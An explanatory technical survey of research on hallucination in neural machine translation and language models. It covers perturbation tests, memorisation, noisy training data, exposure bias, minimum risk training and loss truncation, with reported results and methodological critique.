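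The tokens came from four groups: the 100 most common in the vocabulary, the 100 rarest, 100 in between, and punctuation marks. The program inserted them at the start of the sentence, at the end, just before the last token and at a random point in the middle. According to *Hallucination*, an online explainer of the paper, this made a recurrent model hallucinate on 73% of the sentences in a standard German-English test set with greedy decoding, and on 48% with beam search. (A recurrent model processes text one token at a time while updating a running state.) A very small Transformer, a newer design that compares all tokens with one another directly, hallucinated about 15% of the time.

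Users would see far lower rates than these. If the program tries every token in every position and a single failure counts against the sentence, each sentence has at least 1,200 chances to fail. The test measures how fragile a model is, which may not track how often it hallucinates on unaltered text.

This fragility is well established. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, reused the test but inserted tokens only at the start of the sentence, because that position had caused hallucinations most reliably in the 2018 experiments. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) describes a similar experiment on 200 sentences that a model had translated well. Inserting a marker for an unknown word severely damaged the translations, most of all near the start of the sentence, while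 inserting a common Romanian word in the same positions did less damage. Much larger models have the same weakness, and *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports that the quality of the original translation hardly predicts which sentences will fail.

### Dropout, L2 penalties and perturbed training data

Agarwal and colleagues tried two standard regularisers. Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step (10% in this experiment), so that the model cannot depend on any single one. An L2 penalty adds the squared weights to the loss:

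$$\lambda \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

This penalty treats every weight as equally important and pulls them all towards zero. Korakakis and Vlachos later used a similar penalty with scheduled sampling, but theirs took account of each weight's importance and pulled the weights towards their earlier values. Large weights can turn a small change in the input into a large change in the output, so shrinking them should make the model steadier. Agarwal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ and applied the penalty to all the weights, only the recurrent weights, or only the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network).

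They also tried adding the noise to the training data by including a second copy of each training sentence, with its source perturbed, which doubled the training set. The model could then learn directly that a stray token should not change the translation.

Agarwal and colleagues made two further changes based on a theory about the decoder. A recurrent decoder starts from an initial state and updates it after every token. If small differences in that state grow with each update, one extra token in the source could eventually make the output unrelated to the source. They therefore tied the decoder's initial state to the encoder's final one. In another model, they replaced the usual recurrent units with a kind that cannot behave chaotically.

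The perturbed training data reduced hallucination the most, and the paper's abstract calls the reduction significant. According to a summary by Ji and colleagues, dropout and the L2 penalty on embeddings also tended to reduce the number of hallucinations. The theory about the decoder had less support. The explainer reports that the chaos-free units made hallucination significantly more common, and Raunak and colleagues call the attempts to fix decoder instability inconclusive.

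The best result is also the least surprising, because the test and the extra training data used the same kind of perturbation. Protection was greatest for the token types and positions used in training. Ji and colleagues raise the related objection that a developer has to know what kinds of hallucination a model produces before choosing which perturbations to add. For example, someone worried about medical sentences appearing in translations of film subtitles would not know which token to insert.

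### Medical models on unfamiliar text

Müller and colleagues studied that problem without altering the source sentences. They trained a German-English Transformer on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences and tested it on medical text and four other domains: software documentation, the Koran, law and film subtitles. BLEU was 61.5 on medical text and averaged 11.7 on the other four.

An older statistical system, which assembles a translation from phrases found in its training data, scored almost the same on the unfamiliar text (11.8) but hallucinated much less. If a hallucination is defined as a translation that is inadequate but at least partly fluent, the neural model hallucinated on 35% of out-of-domain sentences and the statistical system on 4%. This definition makes the statistical system look slightly better, because it excludes translations that are both wrong and garbled, and the statistical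 system's output was less often fluent. On the Koran, 2% of its translations were fluent, compared with 36% of the neural model's. But its translations were also more adequate, which Müller and colleagues attribute to a decoding procedure that has to cover the whole source.

Unknown words may explain some of the difference in scores between test sets, but not all of it. Only 2.4% of the words in the medical test set were missing from the training data, against 9% to 20% in the others. But the software, Koran and subtitle test sets had similar shares of unknown words, and the neural model scored 17.1 on software, 1.1 on the Koran and 3.4 on subtitles.

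Müller and colleagues evaluated three remedies for hallucination. The first was source reconstruction from sampled translations, which they took from Niu and colleagues. The second, subword regularisation, varies how words are split into tokens. A translation model normally splits a word the same way every time, but here the training program draws a new split before each pass through the data. "Produktion" might be split into "Produkt" and "ion" in one pass and "Pro" and "duktion" in the next. A smoothing parameter evens out the odds between likely and unlikely splits. At 0.1, the value Müller and colleagues used, a split 1,000 times less probable than another is still drawn about half as often. The sentence and its translation stay the same, so the model should learn not to depend on one particular split. For testing, they used only the most probable split.

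The third remedy was defensive distillation, which computer security researchers devised to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that cause wrong answers. The ordinary medical model served as the teacher. It translated all the German sentences in its own training set with a beam size of 10, and a student model then trained on these translations instead of the human references. The student had the same design as the teacher and started from its weights. Müller and colleagues hoped the method would also help with inputs much further from the training data than a slightly altered image.

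The German-English results were:

| System | Hallucination rate, medical | Hallucination rate, out-of-domain | BLEU, medical | BLEU, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical system | 1% | 4% | 58.4 | 11.8 |
| Neural model | 2% | 35% | 61.5 | 11.7 |
| With subword regularisation | 1% | 37% | 61.4 | 11.2 |
| With defensive distillation | 3% | 33% | 61.1 | 13.1 |
| With source reconstruction | 1% | 29% | 61.5 | 12.5 |

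Only the result for source reconstruction stands out, and it is uncertain. The paper's main author was the only annotator and rated 100 sentences per domain. With 400 out-of-domain sentences per system, the sampling error on the difference between two rates is about six percentage points either way, so the six-point drop is borderline and the two-point changes for the other methods are indistinguishable from zero. This estimate does not include disagreement between annotators, which was considerable when Wang and Sennrich used two.

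The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reconstruction, because Müller and colleagues built the reconstruction model by fine-tuning a model that translates in both directions, and they did not rate that starting model for hallucination. Its out-of-domain BLEU was the same as the ordinary model's, so bidirectional training probably does not explain the whole difference between the reconstruction model and the ordinary one. One of their examples also suggests this. The source says that Turkish production amounts to 1.3% of Chinese production, which the ordinary model translated as "1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell", a cell line used to manufacture drugs. The bidirectional model's translation still mentioned a hamster. After training with reconstruction, the model no longer mentioned one, though it wrote "thekei" for Turkey.

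The counting rule also affects how the methods compare. Subword regularisation made the output more fluent in some domains without making it more adequate. Under this rule, a wrong translation that changes from garbled to fluent becomes a new hallucination, which may fully explain the rise to 37%. Distillation also mostly improved fluency. Reconstruction made the output less fluent, which can lower the rate without any gain in accuracy. However, the share of inadequate translations fell by five points, so most of reconstruction's improvement seems real.

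BLEU would have picked a different winner. Distillation had the highest out-of-domain score of the three, but four points more hallucination than reconstruction.

Müller and colleagues repeated the BLEU tests on German and Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 native speakers. They trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, mostly legal text and press releases, and tested on blog posts. The ordinary model scored 18.9, distillation 19.3, subword regularisation 20.1 and reconstruction 21.2. The bidirectional model used as the starting point for reconstruction had already scored 19.6, which accounts for almost a third of reconstruction's gain over the ordinary model. Subword regularisation thus improved the score on this small dataset, after slightly lowering it in the earlier tests with more data. Nobody rated the Romansh translations for hallucination.

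Of the combinations tested, only reconstruction followed by a second selection step raised BLEU consistently. In that step, the system chose among 50 candidate translations, partly by how well each one predicted the source. As in Tu and colleagues' work, part of the benefit came from better final selection.

Having the right data helped far more than any of these methods. As a control, Müller and colleagues trained an ordinary model on all five kinds of text, and its average BLEU on the four difficult test sets was 35.4, a gain of almost 24 points. The largest gain from the methods they tried, alone or combined, was 1.5 points.

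### Memorised sentences break most easily

Neither of these studies explains why one sentence breaks and another does not. Raunak and colleagues, at Microsoft, suspected that the fragile sentences were ones the model had memorised. They measured memorisation by asking how much worse a model translates a training sentence if that sentence is left out of its training:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid i \text{ included}] - \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

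$M_i$ is the overlap between the model's translation of sentence $i$ and the reference, measured in short sequences of characters. If the models that trained on a sentence average 0.95 and the others average 0.30, its memorisation value is 0.65. A sentence that follows ordinary patterns has a value near zero, because a model can translate it equally well without having trained on it. To estimate the values, Raunak and colleagues trained ten German-English models, each on a random 101,000 of 160,000 sentence pairs.

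They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others, and put each of 30 common tokens at the start of every sentence. At least one token caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and in one of the random sentences. The memorised group produced 431 hallucinations from at most 3,000 insertions. When they measured overlap with BLEU instead, 42 memorised sentences and 2 random ones were affected. With a much cruder measure, whether the whole output matched the reference exactly, the counts were 8 and 4.

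The decoder also used the source differently for memorised sentences. Its attention weights, which determine how much each source token influences the next word, were concentrated on fewer tokens, with more weight on the last one. Earlier researchers had seen this pattern in hallucinated translations. One plausible explanation is that the model uses a few cues in a memorised sentence to reproduce its translation, and that an extra token at the start disrupts those cues.

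The experiment shows an association, and the memorised sentences were also unusual in other ways. They included arithmetic, repeated commands and "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", which the reference translates as a series of gobbles. Raunak and colleagues left open whether such sentences might be fragile because they are unusual rather than because they were memorised.

All these models were trained with dropout at 0.3, three times the rate that Agarwal and colleagues had tried, and they still showed plenty of memorisation. Dropout may have reduced it, but there was no version without dropout to compare.

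### Mismatched pairs and the errors they teach

Raunak and colleagues also looked at hallucinations on unaltered sentences and divided these hallucinations into two types. Detached hallucinations are fluent but unrelated to the source, while oscillatory hallucinations repeat the same few words. The researchers hypothesised that the type depends on the kind of bad pairs in the training data.

To test this, they added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the 160,000 normal ones, about 12% of the total. They built four versions of this noise, which differ in whether the sources and the wrong translations repeat. They then counted by hand how many of 21 test sentences went wrong:

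| Added pairs | Typical output | German-English | English-German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal translation | 0 | 0 |
| Different sources, each with a different wrong translation | Detached | 7 | 3 |
| Different sources that share 21 wrong translations | Detached, mostly copied from the training data | 9 | 2 |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different wrong translations | Repetitive | 16 | 10 |
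| 21 sources, each with one wrong translation 1,000 times | The same wrong translation | 21 | 21 |

The last two rows are easier to explain because the test sentences were in the training data with wrong translations. A model trained on one source sentence with 1,000 unrelated translations has no consistent translation to learn, so it repeats common phrases such as "has been in the past". If the source sentence instead appears 1,000 times with the same wrong translation, the model learns that translation perfectly.

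The first two kinds of noise are more worrying because the test sentences were not in the training data. The noise consisted of other sentences from the same collection of text, paired with wrong translations. With the shared wrong translations, the model translated a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation in future as a footballer's remark about victory. Eight of the nine German-English failures of this kind were exact copies of a reference from the training data.

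With only 21 test sentences, the differences between the first two patterns mean little, and the effects were much weaker from English to German. The link between many translations for one source and repetitive output is clearer because it is strong in both translation directions.

BLEU scores on the standard German-English test set barely reflected the damage. The clean model scored 33.65 and the four noisy models ranged from 33.26 to 34.03, with three scoring slightly higher than the clean one. A developer who chose a regulariser by BLEU could easily miss this kind of damage.

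Real data contains such pairs too. In the original 160,000 pairs, Raunak and colleagues found a German sentence meaning "and we had no idea where he was" matched with "it looks like the technological problem is solved".

### How distillation and back-translation copy the errors

Many translation systems train on text that another model has produced. In sequence-level distillation, a teacher model translates the training sources and a student model learns from those translations, as in Müller and colleagues' defensive distillation. In back-translation, a model for the opposite direction translates target-language text, and its output becomes the source side of new training pairs. Both methods can pass on the first model's hallucinations.

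Raunak and colleagues checked this by counting hallucinations automatically. They used a program to score how similar each translation was in meaning to its source, and took the 1% of pairs with the lowest scores. They counted a translation in this group as a hallucination if it also appeared as the translation of another source sentence, or if it repeated a phrase noticeably more than its source did.

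For distillation, the teachers translated the clean training sentences. The human translations of those sentences contained 41 suspected hallucinations. A teacher trained without added noise produced 120, the teacher trained on shared wrong translations produced 688, and the other noisy teachers produced between 119 and 136. The added noise therefore did not cause the increase from 41 to 120. The counting method could explain part of that increase, because a model tends to give similar sources the same standard translation. The 688 is harder to dismiss, since the 1% cut-off allowed only about 1,600.

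For back-translation, the English-German models translated a million English sentences. The model trained on shared wrong translations produced 7,280 suspected hallucinations; the method could count at most 10,000. The model whose bad pairs were all different produced 5,009. The other two noisy models produced 3 and 12, but the count misses most repetitive output. Without a model trained without the noise for comparison, it is unclear how many of the 5,009 and 7,280 the noise caused.

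Back-translation could also change the type of error. If a model gives many English sentences the same German translation, the new training set pairs one German source with many different English references, the pattern that produced the most repetitive output. Raunak and colleagues did not train a further model on the generated data, so nobody knows how much of this would have reached the final translations.

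Raunak and colleagues' distillation result is compatible with Müller and colleagues' small drop from 35% to 33%, because Raunak and colleagues counted errors in the teacher's output, while Müller and colleagues rated the student's translations of unfamiliar sentences. The distillation result is still a reason to doubt distillation as a remedy for hallucination. The student's loss favours reproducing all of the teacher's translations, and nothing in the training data marks which ones were invented.

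### Regularising a model without cleaning its data

Dropout and L2 penalties can be useful against isolated bad pairs, because they make it harder to fit a single odd example. The mismatched pair about the technological problem had a memorisation value of only 0.08, so the models had mostly failed to learn it. But a thousand sources that share one wrong translation form a pattern, and a penalty on large weights does not distinguish it from a genuine one. The models that Raunak and colleagues trained on noisy data hallucinated even with dropout at 0.3.

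Perturbed training data may even make this worse. If the program adds a slightly altered copy of every source, each wrong translation belongs to two sources, which is a small step towards the pattern of shared wrong translations. None of these studies tested the combination, but it would be wise to remove bad pairs before copying them.

Stronger regularisation also has a drawback. Raunak and colleagues build on a theory that some memorisation is necessary, because language contains many rare constructions and a model may handle them well only if it memorises the few examples in its training data. A regulariser strong enough to prevent memorisation would also make the model worse at rare sentences with good references. Raunak and colleagues suggest adding more examples like the memorised ones, so that they are no longer rare.

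For bad references, they suggest filtering the data or using a loss that gives outliers less influence, such as loss truncation, but they tested neither. Their noise experiments suggest a limit to using such a loss. The model trained on each wrong translation 1,000 times reproduced all of them exactly, and by then those pairs must have had a very low loss. A method that looks for bad data among the examples with the highest loss would miss them unless it caught them early in training.

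## 2020 to 2021: testing whether exposure bias causes hallucination

Müller and colleagues' medical translation model hallucinated on about a third of unfamiliar sentences, and they did not establish why. Wang and Sennrich used the same data to test whether exposure bias was a cause. A model with exposure bias relies too much on the preceding tokens. This should do little harm on familiar text, where the first few tokens are usually right, but much more on unfamiliar text, where they are often wrong. Training the model on its own output should therefore reduce hallucination mostly on unfamiliar text.

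### Fine-tuning on four sampled translations

Wang and Sennrich trained Transformers with log loss and then fine-tuned them with minimum risk training, which lowers the expected error of translations sampled from the model. To reduce computation, they sampled four translations per source sentence, compared with 100 in Shen and colleagues' work. They measured error as 1 minus a sentence-level version of BLEU. They left the reference out of the sample, so the model learned only from its own translations, scored against the reference.

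They first checked the method on a standard German-English dataset of 180,000 sentence pairs, where it raised BLEU from 34.7 to 35.2. For the main experiment, they trained on medical text and tested on the same four unfamiliar domains as Müller and colleagues. Two annotators gave about 3,600 ratings on three-point scales for fluency and adequacy. As in the earlier study, they counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent.

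Out-of-domain hallucination fell from 35% to 29% in the first pair of models and from 33% to 26% in a second pair, trained with a regulariser called label smoothing. BLEU on medical text hardly changed (58.3 to 58.4 and 58.9 to 58.8), while out-of-domain BLEU rose by 0.5 and 0.8 points. The annotators rated 500 out-of-domain translations per system, so the sampling error on each difference is just under six points. Both drops are therefore statistically significant, the first only narrowly. The models had hallucinated on only 1% or 2% of medical sentences before the fine-tuning, and the annotators did not rate medical translations after it.

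In one example, the baseline translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", while the fine-tuned model wrote "We have found it". In another, the source is an instruction not to listen to those who deny the truth. The baseline produced "Do not drive or use machines", and the fine-tuned model wrote "Do not apply to dleugner", a mangled copy of the German word for a denier. The annotators rated both of these translations inadequate, but the fine-tuned model's was also not fluent, so it no longer counted as a hallucination. Part of the measured drop in hallucinations therefore comes from worse English. Wang and Sennrich still prefer the mangled version because it is at least an attempt to cover the source.

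### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target that the model has to predict. It takes a small share $\epsilon$ of the target away from the reference token and spreads it over the whole vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

$$L = -\sum_t \left[(1-\epsilon)\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \frac{\epsilon}{V}\sum_{k=1}^{V} \log P(k \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

These experiments use $\epsilon = 0.1$, so the loss is lowest when the model gives a fully predictable token a probability of about 0.9. A higher probability raises the loss, so the model cannot fit its training data as tightly.

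Label smoothing alone raised out-of-domain BLEU from 9.7 to 11.2, but hallucination fell only from 35% to 33%, which could easily be chance. Minimum risk training without label smoothing raised BLEU a third as much, to 10.2, but hallucination fell to 29%. So label smoothing seems to have improved the translations mostly in ways other than reducing hallucination, and a developer who compared these two models only by BLEU would have picked the one that hallucinated more.

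The two methods worked better together. In the German-Romansh experiment, minimum risk training added 0.7 BLEU on unfamiliar text for the smoothed model and only 0.1 for the unsmoothed one.

### Random sentences as distractors

Wang and Sennrich next tested for the over-reliance directly. They gave the model finished sentences, rather than letting it translate, and recorded the probability it assigned to each token. For every out-of-domain source sentence, they had the model score the reference and a distractor, a random sentence from the medical test set with the same length as the reference. At each position, the model received the preceding tokens of the sentence it was scoring.

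The baseline gave the reference translation a clearly higher probability than a random medical sentence only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave both about the same probability per token. A model that has already written "Do not drive" may therefore complete the medical warning without a drop in probability, even when the source is about something else. Minimum risk training raised the probabilities at later positions for both kinds of sentence, but more for the references, so continuing a hallucination now scored slightly lower than the reference at every token.

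The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the distractors were medical sentences, which the model had been trained to produce, while the references came from unseen domains and would have had low probability anyway. However, Wang and Sennrich report similar trends when the references were also medical. The main difference was at the start of the sentence, where the model gave medical references a much larger probability advantage over distractors. A hallucination then rarely gets past its first few tokens, which would explain why these models seldom hallucinated on medical text despite the same over-reliance.

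### Why wider beams hallucinate more

The distractor result also suggests a reason why translations often get worse with wider beams, besides the bias towards short outputs that Tu and colleagues saw. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.2 in a faithful translation and 0.02 in a medical sentence. If every later token has a probability of 0.30 in the faithful translation and 0.35 in the medical sentence, the medical sentence becomes more probable overall after 15 more tokens. A narrow beam would probably have discarded it at the first token, but a beam of 50 may keep it long enough for it to be chosen.

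The hallucination rates on unfamiliar text, with BLEU in brackets, fit this explanation:

| Training | Beam size 1 | Beam size 4 | Beam size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 28% (8.9) | 35% (9.7) | 37% (9.3) |
| Log loss, then minimum risk training | 24% (9.1) | 29% (10.2) | 33% (9.9) |
| Log loss with label smoothing | 27% (10.6) | 33% (11.2) | 39% (9.4) |
| Label smoothing, then minimum risk training | 24% (11.3) | 26% (12.0) | 32% (10.9) |

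Every system hallucinated least with greedy decoding (beam size 1), although beam size 4 gave the best BLEU. Minimum risk training lowered the hallucination rate at every beam size, but it is less clear whether it made the models less sensitive to beam size. Wang and Sennrich emphasise that, with label smoothing, it reduced the increase in hallucination between beam sizes 1 and 50 from 12 points to 8. Without label smoothing, the increase was 9 points both before and after. Wang and Sennrich also rated only 200 translations per system at beam sizes 1 and 50, so even the gap between 39% and 32% is within the sampling error.

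Two other experiments offer some support for this. When adapting a model to a new kind of text, *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* found that widening the beam from 5 to 50 lowered the original model's BLEU slightly, from 20.35 to 20.10, but had almost no effect after minimum risk training (27.08 and 27.09). In the GPT-2 experiment by Arora and colleagues, switching from greedy decoding to a beam of 5 raised the excess accumulated error from 61% to 70%.

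### Prefixes or loss?

Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias contributes to hallucination. But minimum risk training changes several things at once. The preceding tokens come from the model instead of the reference, there is no fixed next token to predict, and the loss scores the whole translation. The new loss alone could reduce hallucination, because it penalises sampled translations unrelated to the source whether or not the model relied too heavily on the preceding tokens.

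Choshen and colleagues trained a translation model on its own samples and gave every sample a reward of 1, regardless of quality. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.72, compared with 30.73 when they used a real reward, so the information in the reward contributed almost nothing. They suspect that training only made the model's most probable tokens even more probable.

*Revisiting the Weaknesses* reports the opposite. A constant reward and training the model on its own translations each gained only about 0.1 BLEU. When the model had to adapt to a new kind of text, informative rewards gained up to 4.5 BLEU with a single sample per sentence and 6.7 with minimum risk training. The paper suggests that Choshen and colleagues saw no difference because they tested on familiar text, where there was little left to learn. Wang and Sennrich's gains were on unfamiliar text, so this result is more relevant to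 them, and it suggests that the loss, rather than the prefixes, produced them. It is not decisive, because Wang and Sennrich's model was never trained with rewards for unfamiliar text, and neither Choshen and colleagues nor *Revisiting the Weaknesses* counted hallucinations.

A constant reward also does not isolate the effect of the prefixes, because it teaches the model to repeat its own mistakes. A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same reference targets with the same loss, but have one continue from reference tokens and the other from its own tokens. It would then count each model's hallucinations. Scheduled sampling comes close to this, but Korakakis and Vlachos did not count hallucinations when they tested it.

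### How much a prediction relies on the source

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, directly measured the supposed over-reliance on preceding output tokens. Their method starts from the score of the token the model favours and traces it backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the values that produced it, in proportion to their positive contributions. For example, if two values contributed three units and one unit, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the score. The total never changes, so every source token and every preceding output token ends up with a share of it.

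They applied this to an English-French model trained on a million sentence pairs, and gave it three kinds of prefix: the start of the reference, the start of its own translation, or the start of an unrelated sentence. An unrelated prefix reduced the source's share at every position, even when it was only one token long. This is consistent with the idea that a bad start can make a model stop using the source.

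The result for the model's own translations fits the theory less well. The model relied on the source more when it continued its own translation than when it continued the reference. Voita and colleagues think this is because model translations are simpler and contain fewer rare words. So on ordinary text, a prefix does not draw the model away from the source just because the model generated it. The prefix has to be badly wrong, which happens far more often on unfamiliar text.

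They also compared training methods, including one that keeps log loss and the reference targets. Word dropout replaces a random 10% of the tokens that the model reads with random other tokens. Applied to the preceding output tokens, it exposes the model to imperfect prefixes and changes nothing else. Voita and colleagues also applied it to the source, where it should not affect exposure bias. With unrelated prefixes, the results were:

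| Change in training | Source's share of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | Highest of all the models |
| Word dropout on preceding output tokens | Higher than with ordinary training |
| Word dropout on the source | Lower than with ordinary training |

This result is the best evidence that the prefixes matter independently of the loss. But the model may simply learn to rely less on whichever input contains random noise. The random tokens did not resemble the model's own mistakes, so the experiment does not show that those mistakes have to be in the training data.

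Minimum risk training also concentrated the source's contribution on fewer tokens, while both kinds of word dropout spread it more widely. The effect of minimum risk training therefore probably involves more than better practice with imperfect prefixes. Voita and colleagues did not count hallucinations, and a model that draws heavily on the source can still mistranslate it.

### Medical titles with no translation

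Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training*, found that minimum risk training also seemed to help with a different problem, mismatched training pairs. They translated abstracts from Medline, a database of medical papers. When an article is not in English, its English abstract often begins with a translated title in square brackets that the original abstract lacks. In one training pair, the English text is a bracketed title about conflicts of interest in wound care followed by the word "Background", while the German text has no title and says that industry is increasingly courting nurses.

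A model fine-tuned on such pairs with log loss learned to mishandle bracketed titles. It translated one about work-related strain and sleep quality as "Zusammenfassung", the German for "summary". After minimum risk training, the model translated the title correctly. (The researchers used a variant that scores several sampled sentences together, which makes training less sensitive to any one of them.)

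Their other example is less reassuring. The source text is the title of a study on the effectiveness of compression garments for canoeists. The log loss model left out the garments. The model with minimum risk training included them, but it turned the title into a sentence stating that the study had led to the garments' effectiveness, which is not in the source.

Saunders and Byrne use "exposure bias" to mean exposure to mistakes in the training data. The term usually refers to a problem with the preceding tokens, which was not the problem here. Log loss directly raises the probability of a wrong reference, while minimum risk training only uses the reference to compare translations that the model already produces. If minimum risk training also helps with bad references, a fall in hallucination after using it does not show that exposure bias in the usual sense was the cause.

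The obvious alternative was to remove the pairs with bracketed titles, which left 96% of the data. With log loss, this raised German-English BLEU on the development data from 41.1 to 41.4 and lowered English-German BLEU from 32.2 to 31.8. Minimum risk training on all the data scored 41.3 for German-English and 33.0 for English-German. These differences are small, and BLEU is a poor guide here because some references omit the title too. Saunders and Byrne give no hallucination rate. They found that deleting the square brackets from the source seemed to help, but that works only if a developer already knows what triggers the problem.

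### How large is exposure bias?

Other researchers doubted that exposure bias was large enough to matter. A common argument that it did matter was that the end of a translated sentence is usually worse than the beginning, as if errors had accumulated. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2018) tested this explanation by training models to generate sentences from the last word to the first. If accumulated errors were the main cause, the left half of the sentence should then be worse, because the model generates it last.

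The left half of the translation was still better when the model wrote backwards. For German-English, the ordinary model scored 10.17 BLEU on the left half and 8.39 on the right, and the backwards model scored 9.41 and 7.83. (The scores are low because they compare half a translation with a whole reference.) In translations into Japanese, the right half was better, whichever direction the model wrote in. Wu and colleagues attribute this to grammar. English tends to put the main subject first and add details later, while Japanese does the reverse, and the details are harder to predict.

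They did find that errors spread. Supplying the correct preceding words during testing improved an English-Chinese model by 1.70 BLEU in the first half of the sentence and 2.64 in the second. They conclude that the effect exists but that the literature overstates it.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, reached a similar view with language models trained on Wikipedia. They compared a model's continuations of real text with its continuations of text it had written itself. Real text improved most automatic scores by about 1% or less, and the gain did not grow as the preceding text got longer. Human raters scored the continuations' quality at 3.61 out of 5 after 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's own. The model even recovered after reading text with its words shuffled. Arora and colleagues, who did find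 accumulating errors in GPT-2, object that Wang and Sennrich never formally defined exposure bias, so the link to hallucination remains weak.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as recovery. He et al. studied free continuation, where a model recovers if it returns to writing sensible text. A translation model can do that and still hallucinate, since "Do not drive or use machines" is sensible text even when it is unrelated to the source. Free continuation has no source, so their scores could not measure whether a model ignored one. They also acknowledge that a model that chose words without regard to context would pass their test.

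Exposure bias can have a small effect on familiar text and still have a large one on unfamiliar text. Wu et al. and He et al. tested models on text similar to their training data, where Wang and Sennrich also found few hallucinations and almost no benefit from minimum risk training.

### False statements that lead to more

Researchers have since tested how errors spread in large language models, where "hallucination" also covers false statements about the world. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked long answers claim by claim and found that larger models made fewer errors, but each error raised the risk of another by more. In the smallest Qwen3 model, 74% of claims were unsupported when they followed a supported claim, and roughly 80% when they followed an unsupported one (1.08 times as high). In a model with 8 billion parameters, the share rose from 29% to roughly 50%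 (1.71 times as high).

Errors could also cluster because some topics are harder. Chakrabarti therefore looked only at answers with both supported and unsupported claims, and the pattern remained. In a further experiment, a stronger model ran alongside the one writing the answer. Where the two disagreed strongly, the program reduced the probability of tokens on which their disagreement was unusually large or small, while keeping the average disagreement the same. With the best setting for each of six models, this cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Some of that benefit may come from the stronger model's knowledge, since its probabilities determined which tokens to suppress.

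In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) changed the prefix. They collected 111 answers in which one of three language models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well, with 60.8% of answers free of later errors, compared with 54.6% for the correct fact in the same set of answers. When asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases, so the first error was rarely a slip on a fact they could otherwise state.

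How they selected answers probably exaggerates the effect. They chose answers that continued after an error, and almost any change to such an answer gives the model another chance to avoid the later errors. The finding that the correct fact did no better than a false one is harder to dismiss, although the questions were obscure and 72 of the 111 answers came from a single model.

Neither study changed how the models were trained, and one error can lead to others even when the training is not at fault. In human writing, a text with one false claim is more likely to contain another. A model that had learned this pattern perfectly would become less reliable after its first mistake, even without exposure bias.

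## 2020: ignoring training examples with high loss

Training a model on its own output doesn't clean up the references, so noisy ones can still mislead it. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, proposed identifying noisy references by their high loss and ignoring them. They argue that the problem comes from log loss, because its penalty for giving a reference too little probability has no upper limit, however bad the reference is.

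### Headlines that need outside facts

The main dataset was Gigaword, a collection of 3.8 million news headlines, each paired with the first sentence of its article. One of these sentences reports that Microsoft is finally unveiling a new operating system for personal computers after five years. Its headline is "Microsoft Makes Long-Awaited Software Upgrade Available to Businesses Thursday", but the sentence does not mention Thursday or businesses. To give this headline a high probability, a model has to learn to add a weekday without evidence, and it will then do the same for other articles.

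Kang and Hashimoto classified 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% were noisy, meaning that they needed facts absent from the source. Under an ordinary model, the noisy headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. A difference of 13.8 makes a headline about a million times less probable. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% were noisy. By these figures, the noisy headlines account for almost half of the total loss (47%), so a model can greatly lower its loss by getting better at guessing unsupported facts.

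Much of this noise comes from using only the article's first sentence as the source. Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, had three people judge 1,000 Gigaword pairs. By majority vote, 70.3% of the headlines followed from the first sentence and 92.8% from the full article. The Microsoft article probably mentioned Thursday too. A model given only the first sentence has to fill in such details without evidence and can get them wrong. One model they examined produced a headline saying that home sales had risen in November, apparently because the source mentioned a tax credit expiring "this fall", although the article dated from August.

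High loss is an imperfect sign of noise. Kang and Hashimoto's noisy examples include "Milk on Her Lip Shalala Raises Eyebrows", for an article about Donna Shalala wearing a milk moustache to promote public health. The wordplay would make that headline hard to predict even with all the facts. Conversely, an unsupported detail like the weekday in the Thursday headline can add little loss. If a model expects a weekday and spreads its probability evenly over all seven, the word adds only 1.9, far less than the average gap of 13.8. An otherwise conventional headline with an invented weekday could therefore easily pass as clean. On other summarisation data, *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found only a marginal difference in loss between clean and noisy examples.

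### A distance with an upper limit

Kang and Hashimoto wanted a measure of fit that a few bad references could not dominate, and chose total variation distance. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, it is half the sum of the differences in probability over all possible outputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

The distance also measures how well an ideal judge, who knows both distributions, can tell whether a text came from a person or the model when each is equally likely. If the judge's error rate is $e$, the distance is $1 - 2e$. It is 0 when the judge can only guess, and so is wrong half the time, and 1 when the judge is never wrong.

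Suppose again that 30% of the references for some kind of source add a birthplace that the source does not give, and that a model never adds one but otherwise matches the references perfectly. The judge should attribute every text with a birthplace to a person and every other text to the model. The judge will then be right 65% of the time, so the distance is 0.30. The KL divergence from the references to the model is infinite.

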